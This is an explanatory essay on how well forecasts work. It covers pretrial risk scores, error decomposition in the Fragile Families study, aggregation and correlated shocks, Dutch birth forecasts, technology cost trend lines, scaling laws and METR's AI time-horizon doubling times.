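Most studies of these tools measure ranking with the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed, six pretrial tools had AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Very few studies reported calibration.

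Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, checked the Public Safety Assessment against 10,872 felony cases in two of New Mexico's judicial districts. This was a harder test than the Fragile Families contest, because the tool's developers had built it earlier, from cases in other places. The tool gives each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new crime before the case ends. Among defendants with the lowest score, 8% had a new arrest or charge, compared with about 40% among those with the highest.

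The scores do sort people, since the top group's rate is five times the bottom group's. But most of the people with the worst possible score had no new arrest or charge. The tool's separate warning flag for violence was less accurate, as in earlier studies in the state, possibly because violence is rare. Severson and colleagues recommend that courts keep using the tool and that judges get more information about its uncertainty. It is unclear how well the tool works in the other districts. The researchers dropped about 80% of their 53,268 cases, largely because jail records were missing or unreliable.

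### A thousand people in a 60% band

Suppose a well-calibrated tool gives 1,000 defendants each a 60% chance of a new arrest within two years. The expected number of people arrested again is 600. If the cases are independent, chance will typically move the total by about 15 either way (the square root of 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4), so it will almost certainly fall between 550 and 650. A county planning its jail space could rely on that forecast, provided that policing and crime stay as they were when the tool's developers collected their data.

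A judge knows much less about any one of these defendants. The best guess is "yes" for every person in the band, and it will be wrong about 400 of them. The judge can't tell which 400 from the score, because everyone in the band has the same one. The campaign group Movement Alliance Project makes this point about validation reports, which describe how groups turned out rather than how a specific person will turn out.

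Calibration also doesn't mean that each defendant's own risk is 60%. As with the eviction forecasts, a second tool with better information could be equally well calibrated but more informative. If it split the same 1,000 people into 500 with an 80% risk and 500 with a 40% risk, guessing "yes" for the first group and "no" for the second would misjudge 300 people instead of 400. Some of the uncertainty that looks like chance in the first tool is therefore due to missing information, and we can't tell how much from calibration alone.

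### Re-arrest as a proxy for crime

Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but no database records that. Researchers instead use new arrests or convictions as a *proxy*, or measurable stand-in. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and some people who are arrested are innocent. The proxy is also coarse in many pretrial studies, which combine all charges, from petty misdemeanors to serious felonies (*How Much Risk, and Risk of What?*, 2026).

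The harm is greatest when the gap between arrests and actual crimes differs between groups. Imagine two neighborhoods in which 300 of every 1,000 released defendants commit another crime. Police patrol one heavily and arrest 200 of the 300, and in the other they arrest 100. A tool trained on arrests would rate people from the first neighborhood as twice as risky, though both groups reoffend at the same rate. The tool would still look accurate and calibrated on holdout data, because those data also record arrests rather than crimes.

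One of the main complaints in *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) is that arrest data are likely to be biased against Black people because of over-policing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in outcomes such as failure to appear in court, which depend less on how many officers a district employs.

### Whether courts should act on the scores

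Imperfect scores could still improve decisions. If a court releases 100 people from a 20% band instead of 100 from a 60% band, it can expect about 40 fewer new arrests without knowing which people would have been arrested. The gain depends on whether judges already sort defendants that well. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) examined whether they do in bail decisions.

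Their main difficulty was that nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. They got around it by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, which was possible because the courts assigned cases to judges at random. What defendants did after lenient judges released them indicates what similar defendants would probably have done if strict judges had released them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize the results. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%, partly because they gave too much weight to the current charge. Following the algorithm instead could have cut crime, which here mostly means failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%.

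These gains are simulated. The one randomized trial of such a tool in a real court covered 1,891 cases and used the Public Safety Assessment. Judges followed its recommendations about 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who saw no score. A different tool used by different judges might do better. For now, the simulation is better evidence that judges are inconsistent than that giving them a score fixes the problem.

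Wang and colleagues object to the practice itself, which they call predictive optimization. It means using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They argue that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, since a higher bail, for example, can itself make reoffending more likely. They also argue that people cannot effectively contest a decision if nobody explains its basis to them. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to show otherwise.

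Another of their objections, about unequal errors, rests on a mathematical result. Suppose a calibrated tool has only two risk bands, 20% and 60%. In one group of 1,000 people, 750 are in the higher band, and in another group of 1,000, 250 are. Among people with no new arrest, the tool labeled 300 of 500 (60%) high-risk in the first group and 100 of 700 (14%) in the second. The tool is equally calibrated for both groups, yet people with no new arrest are about four times as likely to be labeled high-risk if they belong to the first. Whenever the groups' arrest rates differ, no imperfect calibrated tool can equalize both this error rate and the share of rearrested people it labels low-risk.

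More accurate tools would not fully settle this dispute. Someone who evaluates a bail system by its total harm will be satisfied if the algorithm ranks defendants better than judges do. Someone who thinks each detained person is owed a reason specific to them will not be satisfied, because the 400 people in the 60% band who would have stayed out of trouble lose their freedom either way.

### Which objections apply to forecasting a technology

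The objections about what a court owes a person do not carry over to AI forecasts. The definition that Wang and colleagues use covers only predictions about an individual's future, so it excludes AI forecasts just as it excludes traffic prediction, which is about route timings. A forecast that AI systems will pass a certain test by 2028 does not send anyone to jail or give anyone a label to contest. If a government used the forecast to justify a policy that burdens people, it would owe them reasons, but even an unjust policy would not make the forecast less accurate.

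The objection about proxies can apply to AI forecasts too, since a benchmark score may rise faster than the ability being forecast. Wang and colleagues think this mismatch matters more for individuals than for aggregates. For example, if police catch a third of offenders every year, arrest totals will rise and fall with crime, even though the records are wrong about most offenders. If the share they catch changes, the totals mislead as well. The objections about tools that are used in new places, or that change the behavior they predict, also have counterparts in AI forecasting.

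Dressel and Farid's two-variable rule was itself a prediction, and it was clearly better than always answering "no", so it undermined the case for asking 137 questions, not the case for forecasting. Similarly, a detailed model of AI progress should have to beat a simple rule such as "last year's rate of improvement will continue". If it can't, forecasters should use the simple rule.

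## Find the source of the error and ask whether adding up cases removes it

A risk score can be wrong about 400 of the 1,000 defendants in a 60% band and still forecast a county's total arrests well. Someone defending AI forecasts could likewise argue that aggregates are easier to predict than individuals. That argument works only if the individual errors are mostly unrelated to one another, so it depends on where the errors come from.

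### Two components of prediction error

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, looked for the sources of error in the Fragile Families data. They started from a standard result in statistics, which splits the expected squared error of a prediction into two components:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

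E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

Here Y is the outcome, X is the information available beforehand, and f(X) is the prediction. E(Y | X) is the average outcome among everyone with the same X, and Var(Y | X) measures how widely their outcomes spread around that average.

Suppose four children look identical in a survey and end up with grade averages of 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0. A model has to give all four the same prediction, and the best choice is their mean, 3.0. The squared errors are then 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 1, and their average, 0.625, is the irreducible error. A model that has learned imperfectly and predicts 3.2 has an average squared error of 0.665, and the extra 0.04 (0.2²) is learning error.

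Whether error is irreducible depends on the task. No method can get below 0.625 with this information, but one more survey question might tell the four children apart. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) therefore point out that "more data" is ambiguous in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, the working paper that preceded the article. Adding families reduces learning error but not irreducible error. Adding questions reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error, because the model has more combinations of answers to learn about.

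Even if each of the contest's 12,942 variables were a yes-or-no answer, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and the model used them only singly and in pairs, it would still have 500,500 quantities to estimate from 2,121 families.

### What the interviewers learned from 40 families

To find out what the surveys had missed, a team of 16 researchers held 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 of the families. They focused on children whose grades at 15 were much better or much worse than the contest's best model had predicted. They also included some children whose grades the model had predicted well, to reduce the risk of misreading the unusual cases. The person leading each interview knew neither the child's grades nor the prediction.

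Some of the errors came from events after age 9, when the last survey that the model could use was taken. Bella's parents had finished high school, married soon after her birth and held steady jobs. Her mother remembered her as a friendly child who went to school and played. Then her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella struggled in class, got into fights and eventually dropped out.

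Charles's case was less serious. He attended an online school and mostly did well, working in the dining room where his parents could see him. In the one term for which the survey recorded his grades, he worked in the basement and often played video games. His average was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, but the model had predicted 3.15. His mother stopped letting him work in the basement, and his grades recovered.

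No survey at age 9 could have recorded either event. An AI forecast can go wrong in the same way, because a new training method or an interruption in the chip supply may come after the forecast and before the date it refers to. Charles's term also has a counterpart in a developer postponing a release from December to February. A reading at the end of the year then shows no progress, although the series soon catches up. The delay would barely affect an average over several readings, just as the basement would barely affect an average over all of Charles's years in high school.

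Other errors came from facts that existed by age 9 but that nobody had recorded. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was young, and an elderly neighbor got the girl ready for school each morning. Her grandparents provided health insurance and an address that got her into a better school, and later remodeled their basement so that Lola and her mother could move in. The survey did not measure this help, and Lola's average was 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04.

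In AI forecasting, the equivalent is whatever developers know and have not published, such as the performance of an unreleased model. An outsider and a company employee forecasting the same outcome for the same date can face different irreducible errors because they have different information. The missing information may also be easier to identify than it was for the families. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. A wealthy family in another state mentored one boy, and another boy's landlord built him a gym in the basement. With AI, a few facts held by a few companies could make a large difference, and disclosing them would reduce the error.

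The last source of error the interviews revealed was coarse measurement. At age 9, Hennessey was asked how close she felt to her mother and chose the lowest of four options, "not very close". In the interview she described a mother who ignored her when she needed help, fought with her physically and sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. The model could not distinguish her from children whose mothers were merely distant. It predicted a grade average of 2.71, and hers was 1.25.

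A benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions, can be too coarse in the same way at its upper end. Two AI systems that answer every question correctly get the same score, though one may be able to do far harder work. A forecaster who relies on those scores will poorly predict what each system can do next.

In one way, the error of an AI forecast is harder to study than the error of a forecast about a child. With thousands of children, a researcher can find some who look nearly alike and observe how differently they turn out. The group that "looks identical" to today's AI industry consists only of its possible futures, and just one of them will happen. The irreducible error still exists, but nobody can measure it by comparing cases.

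### What averaging does to errors

Lundberg and colleagues say that irreducible error falls only if the task changes. Forecasting a total instead of one person's outcome changes the task, because it changes what is being predicted. In their working paper, they therefore don't see the unpredictability of individuals as a direct threat to estimates of group averages.

How much the change helps depends on the correlation between cases. Suppose that n cases each have variance σ², and that any two of them have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that their luck is unrelated, and a correlation of 1 that they always move together. The variance of their average is

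σ² × [(1 − ρ) ÷ n + ρ]

The variance of the sum consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the sum by n to get an average divides its variance by n², which gives the formula.

The part with n in it shrinks toward zero as cases accumulate. It represents private luck, such as the death of one child's father. The other part, ρσ², has no n in it and stays the same however many cases there are. It represents common shocks, which move all cases the same way. The table gives the typical error of an average (its standard deviation), when the typical error for a single case is 1:

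| Correlation between any two cases | 100 cases | 10,000 cases | 1,000,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

A correlation of 0.01 is too weak to notice between two people, but it makes the average of a million cases about as uncertain as the average of 100 independent ones. In general, averaging a very large number of cases with correlation ρ reduces uncertainty only about as much as averaging 1 ÷ ρ independent cases.

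The same formula applies to pooling several models to improve a prediction. Random forests average many decision trees, which are correlated because they learn from overlapping data. The textbook chapter *Random Forests* explains that this correlation limits how much averaging can achieve, so designers try to make the trees less alike. The same limit explains why averaging gained so little in the Fragile Families contest. In the Dutch births contest, Sivak and colleagues tried averaging the best models' predictions, feeding some models' predictions into others, and merging their variables, but none of this improved the scores.

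### A million people and 150,000 parents

The births contest shows how different the two kinds of error are in size. Its register holdout data covered about 1,000,000 people, of whom 15% had a child between 2021 and 2023. If each person had an independent 15% chance, the total would be close to 150,000, with a typical deviation of only

√(1,000,000 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 357

That is 0.24% of the total. The true figure is somewhat higher because a birth usually counts for both partners. Even if everyone in the data belonged to a couple that had all its children together, the deviation would be about 505, or 0.34%.

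Now suppose that a common shock raises everyone's chance by 5%, from 15% to 15.75%. The total rises by 7,500, which is 21 times the typical deviation due to chance. Doubling the number of people would also double this increase, so the percentage error would stay at 5%.

If shifts of about this size, up or down, are typical, the implied correlation between any two people is about 0.0004 (0.0075² ÷ 0.1275). The shared shift then accounts for about 0.04% of the variance in one person's outcome, but nearly all of the variance in the total for a million people. By the 1 ÷ ρ rule, that total is about as uncertain in percentage terms as a total for 2,300 people with independent outcomes.

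Adding the 5% shift to a model in advance would barely improve its R² on individuals, but it would remove nearly all the error from a forecast of the total. Poor scores in contests to predict individuals are therefore weak evidence that totals are unpredictable. Likewise, a model that predicted individuals well could still miss a change that affected them all.

### Official birth forecasts for the same three years

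CBS's *Forecast*, published by the Dutch national statistics office in December 2020, predicted total births for every year to 2070, including the years of the contest. The following year's *Forecast* revised the figures. The actual numbers are in CBS's *Population growth slows for third consecutive year* (2026). The table also includes a baseline that assumes 168,300 births every year, which was CBS's estimate for 2020.

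| Births in thousands | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 179.4 | 167.5 | 164.5 |
| Forecast made in 2020 | 161.3 (10% too low) | 165.7 (1% too low) | 172.7 (5% too high) |
| Forecast made in 2021 | | 178.5 (7% too high) | 183.1 (11% too high) |
| Same as 2020 | 168.3 (6% too low) | 168.3 (0.5% too high) | 168.3 (2% too high) |

The forecasts were accurate by the standards of the contest. But the forecast for 2021 missed by 18,100 births, more than 40 times the error of about 400 (the square root of 170,000) that chance would typically cause. CBS had expected births to fall because more women were postponing motherhood. Instead, the country had its highest number of births in ten years, and CBS suspected that the coronavirus measures were the reason, according to *Dalende trend zet door*, an article in the Dutch magazine Linda. Whatever the cause, it affected many couples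 in the same year.

After births rose in 2021, CBS raised its forecasts for 2022 and 2023, but births fell back, and the new forecasts were further off than those it had made a year earlier. Assuming no change would have been more accurate than the 2020 forecast in all three years. Three years around a pandemic are too few to judge CBS's methods, and assuming no change would fail badly if births were steadily rising or falling. Still, the example shows that a forecast of an aggregate can be fairly accurate without improving on a very simple rule.

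Other totals in the 2020 forecast were no more accurate. Deaths exceeded the forecast in each of the three years, by 7% to 8% in 2023 and by slightly more in the other two. Immigration in 2022 was 403,100, compared with a forecast of 279,000, mainly because many refugees arrived after Russia invaded Ukraine.

The Dutch population grew by 221,200 in 2022, more than twice the forecast of 105,600, but the error was only 0.7% of the population of 17.5 million. The size of a population is easy to forecast two years ahead because nearly everyone who will belong to it is already there, while the change is harder to forecast. A measure of AI ability that rises quickly has much less of this inertia, so forecasts of it depend heavily on getting the change right.

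CBS allows for sources of error other than chance when it forecasts totals. Its *Key figures of the population forecasts 2020-2070* put births in 2030 at 200,583, with a 67% chance that the number would fall between 184,254 and 216,400. That range extends 8% either way, about 36 times the margin needed to allow for chance alone. Even this may have been too narrow, since the 2020 forecast had births rising to 185,300 by 2025 and the provisional count for that year was 165,900.

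### 21 million people by the year 2000

The best-known failure in Dutch population forecasting was much larger. In 1965, CBS thought the Netherlands would probably have 21 million inhabitants in 2000 and did not rule out 50 million in 2050. The actual population in 2000 was 15.9 million. Gjaltema (2003), in *Half a Century of Population Forecasting in the Netherlands*, traces the error mainly to the assumptions about fertility. CBS assumed more than three children per woman in the long run, but the rate in 2000 was 1.72. For the period 15 to 19 years after the forecast, CBS predicted more than twice as many births as there were.

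The forecast covered millions of couples, so chance differences between them had almost entirely canceled out. The remaining error came from a change in how many children couples wanted and had, which went in the same direction across the country. The drop in births among married women from 1964 to 1965 was the fastest on record. CBS cut its forecast of the population in 2000 to 17.9 million in 1967, 17.1 million in 1970 and 15.7 million in 1972. *Bevolkingsprognoses* (1974), a paper by the Dutch government's scientific advisory council (WRR), attributed the frequent revisions to the sudden fall in marital fertility.

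The 1972 forecast looks excellent in hindsight, but its errors partly offset one another. It predicted too many births and too many deaths for 2000, and it assumed that immigration and emigration would balance, when immigration exceeded emigration by more than 50,000 that year. A total can be right because errors in its components cancel, but they may not cancel again.

Gjaltema also found that the average percentage error in births was 2.8 times as large five to nine years after the start of a forecast as in the first five years. After ten to fourteen years it was 1.5 times as large as after five to nine, and then it grew by only about a tenth. The two most accurate forecasts, from 1951 and 1975, had little in common except their timing. The 20 years after 1951 mostly preceded the fall in fertility, and by 1975 the fall was nearly over. For the 1970s, the forecasts that CBS made around 1950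 were more accurate than those it made 15 to 20 years later, even though the later ones used more recent data.

The record supports the claim that aggregates are easier to predict, with a large qualification. Forecasts of births did well while people's behavior was stable and badly when it changed, and adding up births across an entire country did not prevent those errors.

### The AI frontier is a maximum

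Many forecasts of AI progress concern the *frontier*, which is the ability of the best system that exists at a given time. The frontier depends on whichever of a handful of competing developers is ahead, so it is a maximum. Luck affects a maximum differently from an average such as a birth rate.

Suppose five developers' systems score 50, 52, 54, 58 and 60 on a test. The average is 54.8 and the frontier, the highest score, is 60. If the leader's next system fails and its score falls to 50, the average drops by 2 points, and so does the frontier, because the runner-up now leads with 58. If the runner-up instead makes a discovery and rises from 58 to 70, the average rises by 2.4 points and the frontier by 10. One developer's setback lowers the frontier by no more than the leader's margin over the runner-up, but one developer's breakthrough can raise it by nearly the full gain. Forecasters should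 therefore expect surprises from individual developers to raise the frontier by more than they lower it.

To compare the two measures more generally, suppose that each developer's result is an independent draw from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The average of n draws has a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √n. For the largest of n draws, there is a handy approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, a journal article on extreme values in normal samples. The results are:

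| Number of independent developers | Standard deviation of the average | Standard deviation of the best | Expected position of the best, above the average developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 4.9 |

With five developers, the spread of the best result is a third smaller than that of a single developer's result, and the spread of the average is less than half as large. Adding developers would help someone forecasting the average far more than someone forecasting the frontier. The mathematical paper *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) notes that the variance of such a maximum typically shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ log n, whereas the variance of an average of n independent draws shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ n. Even with a million independent developers, the frontier would still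 be a quarter as uncertain as a single developer's result.

Developers' results are also unlikely to be independent, because developers buy similar chips, hire from one another, read the same research and depend on the same investors. In a proof, *Sharp threshold for alignment of graph databases with Gaussian weights* (2020) writes each of N equally correlated draws as a shared term plus a private one, so the largest draw is the shared term plus the largest private term. Similarly, if a shortage of chips takes 3 points off every developer's score, it takes 3 points off both the average and the frontier.

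For five developers, the standard deviations at different correlations are:

| Correlation between developers | Average of five | Best of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The difference between an average and a maximum matters most when developers are independent and almost disappears when they are strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.8, having five developers instead of one reduces the uncertainty by only 6% to 8%.

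One laboratory's luck may also become a common shock. If it finds a better training method and the others copy it within months, the whole field improves. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the limits of prediction, describes how interactions can amplify or dampen the effect of a single event, so that its size is hard to predict even where the overall statistical pattern is known. The formula for averages accounts for this process only if the correlation already reflects it, and a correlation estimated when laboratories published little could be too low for a period when they share more.

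### Adding up over questions and over years

Averaging within one system or over time can also make an AI forecast more accurate. A benchmark score is an average over many questions, and a longer test reduces the effect of luck in which ones a system gets right. Suppose a forecaster expects next year's best system to score 70%, with a typical error of 10 points because the pace of progress is uncertain. On a test of 100 questions, luck with the questions adds a typical error of about 4.6 points, and the two combine to about 11 (the square root of 10² + 4.6²). With 10,000 questions, luck adds only about 0.5 points, and the combined error is still about 10. The longer test measures the system more precisely but does little to reduce the uncertainty about the pace of progress.

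Averaging over years can do more. Suppose a score rises by 10 points in a typical year, with a standard deviation of 4 points, or 40% of the rise. If fast and slow years are independent, the expected rise over four years is 40 points with a standard deviation of 8, or 20%. If one slow year means all the others will be equally slow, the standard deviation over four years is 16, which is 40% of the total, the same as for a one-year forecast.

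Forecasts of Dutch births provide an example of each. The errors in the 2020 forecast, two too low and one too high, nearly canceled, so the forecast for the three years together was only 2% too low. The errors in the 1965 forecast kept the same sign for decades because the fall in fertility lasted. In the interviews, Charles's term in the basement was a passing disturbance, and the death of Bella's father was a lasting one. A five-year AI forecast can still be accurate if a release is delayed, but not if there is an unanticipated, lasting slowdown or acceleration.

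"Aggregates are easier to predict" is therefore a good reply to someone who treats one family's bad luck as evidence about the course of a whole technology. Much of what made the children's grades unpredictable, such as a neighbor's help or a few months of video games, affected only one household and would disappear in a national average. But the same point is a poor reason to expect AI forecasts to be as reliable as forecasts of next year's deaths, because frontier progress depends on a few developers whose fortunes are probably closely linked, and events will unfold only once.

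The working paper by Lundberg and colleagues suggests a better reason for some optimism. They expect life outcomes to usually be hard to predict, but allow for exceptions when the time gap is very short or an earlier value of the outcome predicts the later one well. A forecast that extends a measured AI series by a few months can meet both conditions, and then the last few readings probably help more than any canceling of errors.

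## Test a trend line against the record of past trend lines

Most AI measurement series are short. In January 2026, the best-known one contained only 11 record-setting models, too few to show how far off a forecast from it is likely to be. Other technologies have longer records that can help estimate this error. A forecaster can go back to an earlier year, extend the trend from there, and compare the result with what happened.

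### The record of 53 technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested trend lines on the past costs of products as varied as transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They collected yearly figures for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they started from a past year, used only the five yearly changes before it, and forecast the cost for every later year up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts with known outcomes.

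Their forecasting rule is a *random walk with drift*. Each year, the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift, and n is the shock, with standard deviation σ. On a logarithmic scale, equal percentage changes are equal steps, so a drift of −0.10 is a fall of about 10% a year. Shocks last in this model, so if a shortage raises the price by 15% this year, next year's change starts from the higher price. Fitting a straight line through the whole record assumes instead that the price will return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

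To forecast τ years ahead, they took the average of the last m yearly changes as the drift, multiplied it by τ, and added it to the latest value. Such a forecast has two sources of error. Each future year brings a new shock with variance σ², and over τ years these add up to τσ². The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, because it averages m noisy changes, so it has a variance of σ²/m. The forecast multiplies that mistake by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². The total is

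error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The second term behaves like a common shock, because an error in the estimated drift shifts the forecast for every future year in the same direction. The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back (τ = m), and beyond that point the drift term is larger.

Farmer and Lafond's data on solar panels, for example, cover 33 yearly changes up to 2013, with a drift of −0.10 and a σ of 0.15.

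| | Forecast for 2014 (τ = 1) | Forecast for 2030 (τ = 17) |
|---|---|---|
| τ + τ²/33 | 1.03 | 25.8 |
| Expected change in log cost | −0.10 | −1.70 |
| Typical error in log cost | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Share of the error variance due to the estimated drift | 3% | 34% |
| Chance that panels cost at least as much as in 2013 | 26% | 1% |

The forecast for 2014 is more precise than the one for 2030, but it is a poor guide to whether the price will fall, because a typical shock is larger than one year's drift. The forecast for 2030 could easily be off by a factor of two (e^0.76 ≈ 2.1), yet it leaves little doubt about the direction, because drift grows in proportion to the number of years, while the combined effect of the shocks grows only with the square root of that number.

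The 1% in the table is too low. In the 6,391 test forecasts, errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. One reason is that good years tend to follow good years, while the formula treats years as independent. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 rose to about 5%. They also found that a longer history improved the forecasts, at least up to 16 years, roughly as expected if each technology's drift were constant.

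The record is a less reliable guide to AI than these results suggest, partly because Farmer and Lafond chose the technologies with hindsight. They dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, and a forecaster in 1970 could not have known which those would be. Nuclear power was one of the 13, and for decades experts' forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by about a factor of three. People who extend AI trends select in a similar way, because the famous charts show abilities that have improved.

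AI also improves faster than any technology in the record. Costs fell by roughly 1% to 12% a year for 48 of the 53 technologies. DNA sequencing improved fastest, with a drift of −0.84 a year in the logarithm of its cost, while the best-known measure of AI ability has been growing by 1.2 to 2.3 a year on the same logarithmic scale. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster also had noisier trends, and σ, the size of the noise, was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement.

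### Extending a curve against scale

Some forecasters plot progress against effort instead of time and extend that curve. In manufacturing, the usual version is the experience curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the errors of such forecasts with those of time trends. In the vast majority of cases, both kinds of forecast were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts, so knowing how much factories had produced did little to reduce the errors.

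The AI version of a trend line is the *scaling law*. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its *loss* measures how bad its predictions are. If the model gives the correct next piece a probability of one quarter, its loss on that piece is ln 4, or about 1.39. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss fell smoothly as they increased computing, training data and model size. Loss was roughly proportional to the amount of computing raised to the power −0.05, so ten times as much computing lowered it by about 11%.

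In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted the formula

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (word pieces) in the training data. The 1.69 is irreducible error, since nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. DeepMind's Gopher model had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. With about the same computing power, DeepMind trained a smaller model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.94, and it did outperform Gopher. The 2020 results had implied that developers should spend most of any extra computing on larger models, while the 2022 results implied that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Loss kept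 falling smoothly with scale, but the advice on how to spend the computing changed.

The main objection to forecasting AI from these curves is that they predict loss rather than what a model can do. Suppose a task has ten steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task 11% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Smooth improvement on each step can therefore take a model from rarely completing the task to usually completing it. A forecaster who knew exactly what the loss would be in two years would still need a second curve relating loss to the ability in question, and that curve has no comparable record.

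Recent experience supports the objection. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonably compelling arguments that more computing would bring very fast progress in 2025. That might have meant AI systems that could complete programming tasks that take a person eight hours, with a success rate of about half. By August, developers had greatly expanded *reinforcement learning* (training by trial and error) and finished several training runs much larger than GPT-4's. Progress was somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. GPT-5, released that month, managed tasks that take a person a little over two hours.

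The next documented speed-up had a different source. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) associates it with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Within a few months, developers introduced written reasoning, increased reinforcement learning, and let models use more computing for each answer. The laws of 2020 and 2022 describe the earlier stage in which a model learns from text, so they could not have forecast this change. Both cases are observations, not controlled tests. More computing may still be a major cause of progress, but its effect on a particular ability is much less regular than its effect on loss.

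### Time horizons and their doubling time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks an ability directly. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time human experts need for a software task strongly predicts whether an AI system will succeed at it. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of the successful attempts. It runs each AI system on every task, usually six times, and fits an S-shaped curve relating the system's success rate to the human time. The system's *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

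A system with a 5-hour time horizon has about an even chance of completing software tasks that take an expert 5 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures task difficulty, and that the AI system usually finishes several times faster than the expert. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date and draws a line through the points, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time.

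Published doubling times have become shorter:

| Published | Period or data | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Models from 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | Models since 2023 | 4.3 months (131 days) | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | Models since 2024 | 2.9 months (89 days) | 17 times |
| November 2026 | Updated task set | 3.6 months | 10 times |

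METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the source of the January figures, expands the task set from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. With the new tasks, the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days. The drop most people noticed, from about 7 months to 4.3, compares different periods. On the old tasks, restricting the fit to models since 2023 had already shortened the doubling time from 196 days to 165. The new tasks, along with a slightly different selection of models, shortened it to 131. The new tasks made the line steeper by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

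The latest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the doubling time as 3.6 months and reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

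### Twelve months from a five-hour time horizon

In November 2025, the leading model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of about 5 hours. Twelve months of growth at the three most quoted rates would take it to

- 16 hours if it doubles every 7 months (5 × 2^(12/7)), or 18 with the unrounded 196 days;
- 35 hours if it doubles every 4.3 months;
- 50 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months.

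The highest of these is three times the lowest. Individual models vary much less around a trend line. A line fitted through four leading models of 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, at 60, 121, 214 and 320 minutes) passes within about 25% of each. For a one-year forecast, choosing the right rate therefore matters much more than knowing how far the next model will be from the line.

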